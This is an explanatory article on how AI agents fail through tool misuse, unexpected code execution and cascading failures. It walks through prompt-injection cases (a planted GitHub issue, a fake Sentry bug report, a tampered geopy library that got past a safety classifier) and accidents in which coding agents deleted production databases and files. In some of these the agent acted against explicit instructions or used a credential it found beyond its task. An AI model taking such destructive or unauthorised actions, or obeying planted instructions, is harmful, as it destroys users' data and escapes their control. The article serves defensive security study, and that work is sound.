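# Tool misuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failures in AI agents

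## What is an AI agent, and how do its failures differ from a chatbot's?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out through a tool, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Tools connect the model to databases, email accounts, web browsers, programs and other agents. A chatbot without tools only returns text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how a chatbot suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one. An agent carries out the steps itself, and security practitioners have named the ways this can go wrong, including tool misuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failure.

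### One support ticket, step by step

A company might use an agent to answer support tickets. When a customer writes that a refund has not arrived, the agent has to read the ticket, look up the customer's record and send a reply.

The work starts with the context, all the text the model receives at a given step. The company's software assembles it from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the text of the ticket. Each piece has a role, a label for how much weight it should have. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the roles from highest to lowest priority are system, developer, user and assistant (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

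The model uses this context to produce either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. Here the model requests the customer-lookup tool, with the customer's number as the argument. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. As Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers who build on its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own."

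The company's software now reads the request, runs the database query and adds the customer's record to the context. The model receives the lookup tool's description and result, but never its code. The software calls the model again with the longer context. This time the model outputs a request for the email tool, with the customer's address and a draft reply as arguments, and the software sends the email. When a confirmation comes back, the model writes a closing line such as "I have replied to the customer", and the loop stops because that line is not a tool call. A ticket like this needs only a few rounds, though Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

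The model therefore only produces text, and at the tool call ordinary software turns that text into a query, a payment or an email. This is the natural place for a check, since the software can refuse a request or hold it until a person approves. The agent's final message is also weak evidence of what it did. As Bolin points out, an agent's output is not limited to its message, because its tool calls can change the machine it works on. Someone who reads only "I have replied to the customer" does not know which address the email went to or what was attached.

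Who runs the software depends on the tool. Anthropic executes calls to some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. It can run several rounds of calls before the developer's program receives anything, so the developer sees them only afterwards.

### What surrounds the model

A tool needs authority to act on another system. A credential, which is a key, token or password, provides that authority, and permissions set what the holder may do, for example read customer records but not delete them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes agents that reuse credentials left in their context or memory, so that a powerful token meant for one task ends up with a second agent that should never have had it.

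A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to limit what running code can reach, such as certain folders or the network. It may not cover every tool an agent uses. The sandbox in Codex applies only to the agent's own shell tool, which runs typed commands on the computer. It does not cover tools that the user connects from elsewhere, which Bolin writes are responsible for their own guardrails.

Memory is text, such as summaries, notes and earlier results, that software stores and later puts back into the context. Even a single conversation can outgrow the model's context limit, and Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. An agent may therefore base a decision on a summary of something a stranger wrote days earlier.

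Developers once had to write a separate connection for every data source. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers can expose data through an MCP server, and AI applications that act as MCP clients can connect to it. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's example request for the current version, the client sends the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and its own identity. That version, the fifth, came out on 28 July 2026. By then developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). As a result of this growth, many agents now use tools that their owners did not write.

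Some systems contain several agents. A central agent, often called an orchestrator, splits a job among the others. One might sort tickets, another look up records and a third write replies. Each agent's output becomes input for the next. Newer protocols let agents from different organisations exchange work over the internet.

### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose the support ticket was written by a stranger and contains, besides the complaint, a sentence telling the agent to include other customers' details in its reply. If the agent does so, this is an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in their CV asking for approval. The candidate doesn't need access to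 the recruiter's system to do this.

Older technologies had a similar problem, and engineers solved it by keeping commands and content apart. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the telephone network, where control signals and voices once shared a line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the user's input as an instruction.

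Language models have no equivalent. The company's instructions, the ticket and the customer's record have different levels of trust, but the software turns them all into one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), which the same layers of the model process, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. The model predicts the next token from everything that came before. Developers can mark off untrusted text with labels, separators and warnings. These help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that they "do not create a hard security boundary". To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell looked inside several models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) and found that the models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label.

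Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone without authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". In his view, prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has, so designers should limit what a deceived model can do.

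A model may ignore an injection in its context and continue with the user's task, in which case the attack has failed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between the presence of an injection and its success, because a detector can flag hidden instructions without showing whether they controlled the response.

### A bad answer and a bad action

A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction writes something misleading, which the reader can doubt, check or ignore. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that the same attack on an agent with tools can lead to unauthorised code execution, stolen data or irreversible actions. Agents also work through many steps, so a small early error can lead to a serious action later, when no person may be watching.

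An agent can cause harm without an attacker being involved. In April 2026 a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Customers lost reservations and records. Someone reading a chatbot's bad answer has time to object to it, but nine seconds is hardly enough time to notice an agent's mistake.

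Bad answers also do harm when people act on them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents AIR, a catalogue of 487 public records of agent failures and demonstrated vulnerabilities. Its public site, *Agent Incident Registry* (Enkrypt AI, 2026), describes AIR as a record of what agents did, "not a list of things models said." In 36 of the records, though, a person acted on what an AI system had produced, and 31 of those ended in harm to someone. Having a person in between doesn't guarantee safety, but it gives them a chance to stop the error, and an agent that acts without approval removes that chance.

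### Weaknesses, exploits, incidents and harms

Press reports and security advisories often use "incident" for different things. A weakness is a flaw that could let something go wrong. A demonstrated exploit proves that it can, and usually comes from a researcher who causes no loss. An incident, in the narrower sense, is an attack, failed attempt or accident that happens in actual use. Harm, or realized harm, is a consequence that a real party suffered.

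Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with two events from the summer of 2025. In June, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything. This exploit, EchoLeak, became famous, but the registry classifies it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. In July, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly caused a real loss by deleting a live database, despite repeated instructions to make no changes.

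The same split runs through the whole catalogue, which sorts records by how each event came to light:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an observed attack or attempt) | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure (no adversary supplied the trigger) | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (a reported flaw in a product) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

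Disclosures and demonstrations make up more than half of the records but account for only 5 of the 184 harms, so the overall share of harmful records, 38%, mostly reflects the mix of sources. It can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody has counted the agent runs that ended without trouble, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using it that way. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. The records do show that harm comes from accidents as well as attacks. A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 records. Of those, 81 involved harm, and 34 of the 81 were safety failures, with no adversary behind them.

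### Where the three names come from

The names come from a list by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community of security practitioners known for ranking software risks. OWASP already had a list for applications built on language models, which included "excessive agency" for systems with too much power to act. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that as chatbots gave way to agents, its contributors "felt that we have to go deeper". Their post launched the new list on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the new list, according to OWASP (2025).

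The first category in the OWASP Agentic Top 10 is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do. Tool misuse is second, unexpected code execution is fifth and cascading failures are eighth.

- Tool misuse is harmful use of a legitimate tool by an agent that stays within its permissions.
- Unexpected code execution occurs when code or commands run through an agent on a path that should not have been executable.
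- A cascading failure is a fault that spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or connected systems.

At the support desk, an agent that emailed one customer's record to another would be misusing a tool. If text from a ticket ran as a command on the company's server, that would be unexpected code execution. A cascading failure might begin with one agent wrongly marking an account as fraudulent, after which the others block its refunds and close its tickets. One event can fall under several categories. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues give a real case of tool misuse (Amazon's coding assistant Q) and one of unexpected code execution (the early open-source agent AutoGPT), but none of cascading failures.

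Developers look for such failures by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find out how it fails. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports an exercise in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had memory, email accounts, file systems and a shell. It documents eleven cases, and the agents' behaviour included running destructive commands and disclosing sensitive information. Red-teaming tools automate part of this work by sending adversarial inputs to an AI system and scoring its responses. This method was developed around chatbots, which produce only responses.

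## How does an agent misuse a tool it is allowed to use?

A tool call can be well formed and carry a valid credential but still do harm. The software that executes the call often checks only whether the agent is allowed to use the tool. Permission to use a tool does not establish that the user wanted a particular call.

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarizes the OWASP category as misuse through "unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions, or manipulated tool outputs". This list mixes places where harm can enter the agent's work, such as chaining, with reasons for the harm, such as ambiguous instructions. Separating the two helps because the same bad call can have very different causes, and the fix depends on the cause.

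### Where misuse enters, and why

An agent can misuse its tools at four points in its loop. It may pick the wrong tool. It may pick the right tool but give it the wrong arguments, such as another customer's number. It may make several calls that are each harmless but cause harm in combination. Or it may misread a result and base its next step on the mistake.

Misuse also has four common causes. The request may be ambiguous. The agent may have a false belief about its environment, for example that a live database is a test copy. An attacker may have planted content that the agent reads. The tool may be able to do more than the task requires. The table uses invented examples from a support desk to show how each cause could lead to misuse at each point.

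| Point of entry | Ambiguous request | False belief | Planted content | Tool broader than the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | A customer writes "cancel it", meaning an order, and the agent closes the account | The agent deletes a live record because it takes the database for a test copy | Hidden text in a ticket leads the agent to reset a password instead of replying | The only tool for correcting an address can also delete the customer |
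| Wrong arguments | Two customers share a name, and the agent refunds the wrong one | The agent enters 5000, meaning cents, in a field that counts dollars | An attacker gives their own email address as the customer's new one | The email tool accepts any address, so a typing error reaches a stranger |
| Harmful sequence | A manager writes "send her everything", and the agent looks up staff notes and emails them | The agent looks up a record and forwards it to a stranger whom it takes for a colleague | Hidden text leads the agent to look up other customers and email their details | The lookup returns bank details with the order status, and the agent pastes both into its reply |
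| Misread result | A customer asks "has it gone through?" about a refund, and the agent answers from the payment record | The agent takes a slow response for a failed payment and pays again | An attacker types "identity verified" into a form, and the agent reads it as a staff note | The lookup returns forty records, and the agent takes the first for the right one |

The last column differs from the others because a broad tool seldom causes a mistake by itself, but it determines how much damage a mistake can do. An agent whose tool can only correct addresses cannot delete a customer's record, whatever it believes about the database.

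In July 2026 OpenAI looked into reports that its model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), in the most common case the model tried to change the user's home directory setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Deletion was a suitable tool for clearing a temporary folder, but the model applied it to the wrong target. The users had also given the agent full access and switched off its sandbox, so nothing blocked the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a similar accident with an Anthropic model, which mistook the home directory for a temporary backup.

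A misread result can hide damage as well as cause it. In *Claude Code ate my repo*, spikelab describes a project that used Git, software that records successive versions of a project's files. After Git's index (its list of tracked files) became corrupted, an automatic script created a new index containing only one file. Git compared this with the previous version, which had 876 files, and recorded 875 deletions. A language model then labeled the change as the removal of "archived logs and obsolete project files". spikelab concedes that the label matched the comparison the model received. But the model had no information that the index was corrupted, so the project's history recorded the accident as routine cleanup.

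Attackers can also use tool results to run up costs. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a malicious tool server in a simulator kept returning requests for one more step, which raised a model's output per query up to 658-fold, from 87 to 57,255 tokens. The agent still completed 78% of its tasks, compared with 84% with a benign server.

### Why approving each tool does not approve the combinations

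A company that reviews its agent's tools will naturally take them one at a time, so 12 tools give it 12 items to review. But the agent calls tools in sequence. If it may use the same tool more than once, 12 tools give 12 × 12 = 144 ordered pairs and 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 ordered triples. In general, *n* tools give *n*ᵏ sequences of *k* calls, so a job of ten calls with 12 tools has about 62 billion possible sequences. A thirteenth tool adds one item to the review but 25 pairs and 469 triples. Order matters because an email can leak a record only if the agent reads the record before sending the email.

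These numbers partly overstate the reviewer's problem, because most sequences are harmless and a reviewer can sort tools into groups, such as those that read private data and those that send text outside the company. But they don't account for the arguments, which can make the same pair of tools safe or unsafe. For example, support desks routinely look up a customer and then email that customer.

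Suppose the reviewer approves the lookup tool because it only reads data and the data stay inside the company. The reviewer also approves the email tool because it can't access the database and only sends the text it receives. Both judgements are correct. Then a customer, Ana, writes about a late refund but mistypes her order number and enters one that belongs to another customer, Ben.

1. The agent reads Ana's ticket and calls the lookup tool with the order number. It may read any customer's record, so the software returns Ben's, with his name, address and refund history.
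2. The record is now in the model's context, next to Ana's complaint. The model drafts a reply that quotes the record.
3. The agent calls the email tool with Ana's address and the draft. It may email any customer, so the software sends the message.

Ana now has Ben's address. The database log contains an ordinary read, and the email log contains an ordinary reply. The harm came from carrying data from one call to the other through the model's context, and the software behind each tool handles only its own call. To catch the leak, a check would have to compare the record's owner with the email's recipient, which requires information from both calls.

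A typing error was enough to cause this leak. If a stranger had hidden an instruction in the ticket, the agent might have made the same two calls, and the logs would have looked the same. Removing either tool would stop the leak, but the agent could no longer answer customers' questions about their orders.

### The confused deputy

The support agent acted as a confused deputy when it used the company's authority to give Ana another customer's record. The name comes from an accident Hardy described in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*.

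The accident had happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler collected statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in another file in the same directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

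Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, but it couldn't specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. Forbidding the compiler to write to the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and forbidding it to write user output anywhere in the directory could block users with legitimate access. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

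Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. The user cannot give the compiler a capability for the billing file without having one.

An agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds the company's credentials and takes some of the names, numbers and addresses for its calls from strangers. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, therefore recommends capabilities for agents too. They would help at the support desk, since an agent given access only to Ana's record cannot leak Ben's.

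They help less when one task needs both private data and a way to send text outside. In the compiler, a programmer wrote separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so each piece could use its own capability. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use at every step, and text that an attacker planted in the context can influence that choice.

### An attack through GitHub's tool server

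GitHub is a website where developers keep code in public and private repositories. Its official MCP server lets an agent work on a user's repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, an advisory that the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published on 26 May 2025, describes how an outsider could use this server to obtain private data.

Invariant's researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one that contained instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it. The data included the fictional owner's salary and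 plans to move to South America.

The agent used only genuine tools, with the owner's rights. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, it could reach the private data because the server works on the user's account. Invariant calls the problem a critical vulnerability but stresses that the server's code has no flaw, so GitHub alone cannot fix it with a patch. Willison (2025), in a note also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describes a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. GitHub's server provided all three, so connecting this one product could make an agent dangerous.

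Claude Desktop, the program in the demonstration, by default asks the user to confirm each call. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the leak by checking the agent's actions carefully, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow". Invariant gives no figure. Even an attentive user would first see requests to read issues and then a repository, both normal for such an agent, and the private text would appear only in the last request.

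Invariant suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. Applying this rule requires comparing one call with another, so reviewing each tool separately would not produce it. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, and its evidence is an attack on one of its own accounts, not harm to a real user.

### PocketOS: a deletion without an attacker

In the PocketOS case, nobody planted instructions for the agent to follow. The startup's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, have both given first-hand accounts. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working on a routine task on 24 April 2026 in the staging environment, which developers use for testing. It came across a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found the token it needed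 in a file unrelated to the task. With a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service, it deleted the volume that held the production database.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to everything in the account. Press reports differ on the credential. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Cursor "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which sounds like a deliberate decision, but neither first-hand account supports that reading. PocketOS is a borderline case of tool misuse because the token permitted the deletion, but nobody had given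 the agent the token for this work.

The agent chose a drastic tool when asking the user would have been enough, and it named the wrong volume. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. By that account, a false belief about the environment caused the error, and a token with more permissions than its purpose required allowed the deletion.

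Crane presents this reply as a written confession, but it is weak evidence, because a language model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question and it does not record how the model made its choice. The API request is much firmer evidence. The reply also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. Crane writes that this matches Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, so written instructions failed to prevent the act, as in the Replit deletion.

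Crane and Abdelwahab give different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Crane explains that Railway kept volume backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

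The loss was therefore temporary, but on the Saturday, car rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

#### Who was to blame?

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, but they did not stop this one. Railway deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation and kept the backups beside the data. It had also promoted a tool server for coding agents the day before the incident. Crane anticipates the objection that a better model would have behaved better, and points out that PocketOS was paying for Anthropic's flagship model. Crane leaves the model's own responsibility for a later post.

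Abdelwahab replies that the API treated the request like any other authenticated request, whether from a person or a script, and that the agent had misinterpreted its task. But he concedes that a volume deleted in the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, while the API deleted it immediately. Railway has since given the API the same delay. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* treats this as an admission of some culpability.

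They also disagree about tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the page for creating tokens did not make this option obvious, and this token had the widest scope. Those limits control where a token can be used, but Crane wanted limits on which actions it allows. Even a token limited to the production environment and created to manage domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

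Railway's customers divided along similar lines in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* One customer replied that users would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. Others worried about how much a token could do.

Hardy's account of the compiler also fits this outage, which had more than one cause. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added a permission. Railway's API was likewise reasonable for scripts written by people who knew what they were deleting, but it became dangerous once agents could find a token and act on a guess. The agent guessed wrong, and its error caused an outage because the token was in a file, the token's scope was wide and the deletion took effect immediately.

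An agent can misuse predefined tools by combining them, as Invariant's agent did when it leaked private data through GitHub's MCP server. Abdelwahab now recommends Railway's own MCP server, but goes too far in claiming that its predefined set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

### 48,000 files behind 614 links

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. There is less evidence for this incident than for the PocketOS one. The press reports are based on a Reddit post that is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that there was no independent confirmation of how many files the developer lost.

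The project analysed historical data on stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer wanted the agent to apply and test fixes on a copy of the files, called the mirror, without changing the originals. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the mirror.

Antipov explains that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script followed these links instead of removing them, and deleted the files they led to. Of the 55,550 deletions in its log, 7,332 were of files in the old mirror. The developer identified the other 48,218 as working files.

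The script also damaged the folder where Git keeps a project's history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents of those files were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

Here the agent chose a suitable tool and what seemed to be the right target, since the job required deleting the old mirror. Its mistake was a false belief about the environment. It treated the links as actual folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The developer had told the agent to leave the originals alone, but this did not protect them because the agent used a script that did not distinguish the originals from the copy.

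A person who had to approve each command might well have approved this one, because it would have appeared as a request to run a cleanup script on an old copy, which was part of the job. But that one call made 55,550 deletions, at more than 500 a second. In a review of 12 tools, the tool that runs commands counts as one item. However, an agent can use it to write a script that combines many operations, and the 144 pairs and 1,728 triples of tools don't include those combinations.

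Abdelwahab argues that agents, unlike people, tend to keep going after a mistake when they should stop and ask for help. This agent did tell the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but only after the script had finished.

The Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and many blamed the developer for giving an agent access to files without a remote backup. With a backup, the developer could have recovered the files, but a sandbox that confined the script to the mirror's folder might have prevented the deletion. Antipov points out that Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows.

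## How does an agent come to run code that nobody meant it to run?

The script that deleted 48,218 files was written by the agent itself for a job the developer had given it, but an agent can also run code that comes from a stranger. Coding agents routinely run code when they test projects, install packages, or write short scripts to search or convert files. This becomes a vulnerability when text from an untrusted source reaches something that executes it, such as a shell, a programming language's interpreter, or an editor that starts other programs automatically.

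Whoever wrote the text can then do anything the agent's account on the computer can do. If part of a customer's complaint ran as a command on the support desk's server, it could read passwords, copy the whole database or contact other machines. A review of the agent's tools would not reveal this danger, because the code does not have to use them. Security engineers call it remote code execution (RCE) when an attacker runs code on someone else's machine.

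### Fixed programs and models that write commands

In a classic injection flaw such as SQL injection, a program mishandles its input in the same way for every visitor. An engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and repeat the attack to confirm that it now fails. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, but developers adopted better defaults only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks.

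In an agent with a shell, the model, rather than a programmer, writes each command, using everything in its context. An attacker's text doesn't need to contain code or unusual characters. It can be an ordinary sentence recommending some step, which the model then turns into a command. The same request may produce a different command the next time, so an engineer who repeats an attack and sees it fail once can't conclude that it will always fail.

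Many agents combine a model with fixed code that has conventional software flaws. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two critical vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for connecting models to tools. One was in a search function, where the framework inserted the model's search term into a line of code and ran that line. Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-search agent and used a single malicious prompt to start a program of their choice on the computer. The framework's filter for dangerous terms failed to block theirs.

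The model passed on an attacker's text, but the mistake was in the framework, which executed a search term as code. Microsoft fixed it in version 1.39.4, so developers only had to upgrade, not redesign their agents. Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool argument that the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. That advice works for a hotel search, where the argument should only be a city name, but it is harder to apply to a shell, where the argument is a command.

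### A shell as a tool

Untrusted text can lead to code execution most directly when an agent has a shell or a code interpreter. The developer who provides one assumes that the model will write only commands that serve the user's task. This assumption fails when the model follows instructions in text written by a stranger. The user could catch the mistake if the agent asks for approval, and the developer could catch it when deciding which commands run without approval.

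Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (29 June 2023) describes an early case. Auto-GPT was an experimental agent that used OpenAI's models to split a goal into steps and carry them out. The researchers gave it a seemingly harmless task, such as summarising the text on a website they controlled. That text led the agent to execute code of the researchers' choosing.

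By default, Auto-GPT showed the user each command and waited for approval. But Positive Security found that an attacker could place misleading messages on the user's screen, or benefit from the agent's unreliable announcements of what it planned to do. The user therefore had to decide whether to approve a command using information that the attacker could influence. Version 0.4.3 fixed the misleading messages, but Positive Security lists no fix for the injection itself.

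Some developers add a filter that checks each command against a list of dangerous text. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found ways past such filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents, because a filter and a shell can parse the same text differently.

Planted text can also come from sources other than websites, such as bug reports. In June 2026 the security company Tenet put a fake bug report into Sentry, a service developers use to track errors. According to The Hacker News (2026), the report deceived agents such as Claude Code and Cursor into running code 85% of the time. Reading bug reports is part of a coding agent's normal work, so a user who watched it open this one would have had no reason to object.

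### Agents that inspect other people's code

Companies now also use coding agents to look for security holes in software they did not write. An agent doing this work must read untrusted files and often has a shell to test what it finds. In the AI Now Institute's *Double Agents*, published on 8 July 2026, institute researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf present an experiment on this use of agents.

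The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a malicious program and text meant to make an agent run it. They then asked an agent to test the library's security. They tried this with Anthropic's Claude Code running three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. In all four setups, the agent ran the malicious program without asking the user. The researchers had designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes.

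Both agents were in a mode that lets them approve most of their own commands. A classifier, a model that sorts commands into safe and risky ones, determines when the agent stops to ask the user. The AI Now Institute calls this an out-of-the-box configuration because the researchers added no plugins or special settings, but The Hacker News points out that users have to switch these modes on. The companies advertise them as a safer alternative to letting the agent run every command.

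The classifier therefore replaced the check a user would otherwise make, and it rated the planted program as safe. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the planted files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran it anyway. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether they saw any prompt injection in geopy, and neither model found it.

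The study shows that an attacker can deceive these agents, but it does not measure how often this works. Milanov and Khlaaf write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", without giving the number of runs or failures. They worked in a laboratory with a library they had altered, and they stopped once the planted program started. The Hacker News reported no known use of the method by attackers. Claude Code also has some resistance to cruder attempts. When the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, hid an instruction telling agents to delete tests and code, Claude Code detected it and stopped, although other agents did not.

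The researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company's vulnerability reporting policy covers this kind of attack. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports that neither company had answered its request for comment by publication.

#### What follows for defensive work?

The AI Now Institute concludes that better models cannot remove the weakness, because language models are inherently prone to confusing data with instructions. It advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can execute arbitrary code or reach critical systems. It considers human approval insufficient, since people who have to approve many commands stop examining them closely.

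Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training will not remove the weakness. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli rejects the conclusion that agents are unsuitable for defensive work. Mahammadli attributes the problem to combining untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems in one process, with only a classifier as protection.

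The experiment supports Mahammadli's narrower claim better than the institute's broad one, because every agent in it could both read the library and run commands. The institute replies that limiting agents to reading also removes useful functions, since an agent that cannot run a program may be unable to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. A company therefore has to choose between a less thorough inspection and a risk to the machine that carries it out, and the study does not measure either one.

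### Project files that start programs

A software project contains settings files as well as source code. Some name programs that an editor should start when a developer opens the project, runs its tests or saves a file. Others specify which tool servers a coding agent should use. These files determine what the computer executes, even though they look like data.

Developers accept this arrangement because they assume that one colleague wrote the settings and another reviewed them. That assumption is wrong when the project comes from a stranger. The user can check the files before opening the project, and some programs ask whether the user trusts the folder. However, that question covers everything in the folder, and it often appears before the user has read any of it. The maker of the editor or agent can do more to prevent the problem, because it decides which settings take effect without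 a separate question.

Maher (2026), in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*, writes that a project can influence a coding agent before the user types a prompt. The example comes from research by Datadog, a monitoring company, on tool-server settings in Codex. The model has not yet received a task at that stage, so improving its judgement would not prevent the problem.

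In May 2026 Adversa AI showed that a malicious project could run code after a single click in the agents Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI. According to the AI Now Institute's study, Anthropic had released three patches against injection through settings files in the previous six months. The attack on geopy used ordinary documentation instead of settings files. Documentation does not trigger Claude Code's prompt about trusting a folder, and an agent has to read it to understand the project.

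### Installed packages

Most programs depend on packages, which are code that developers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Installing a package can run code immediately, and using it always does. A developer who installs one assumes it still comes from its usual maintainers and that nobody has tampered with it. The maintainers and the registry can check this, and so can a company that decides which versions its staff may use. An agent weakens the company's check if it selects and installs packages during a task without anyone reviewing its choices.

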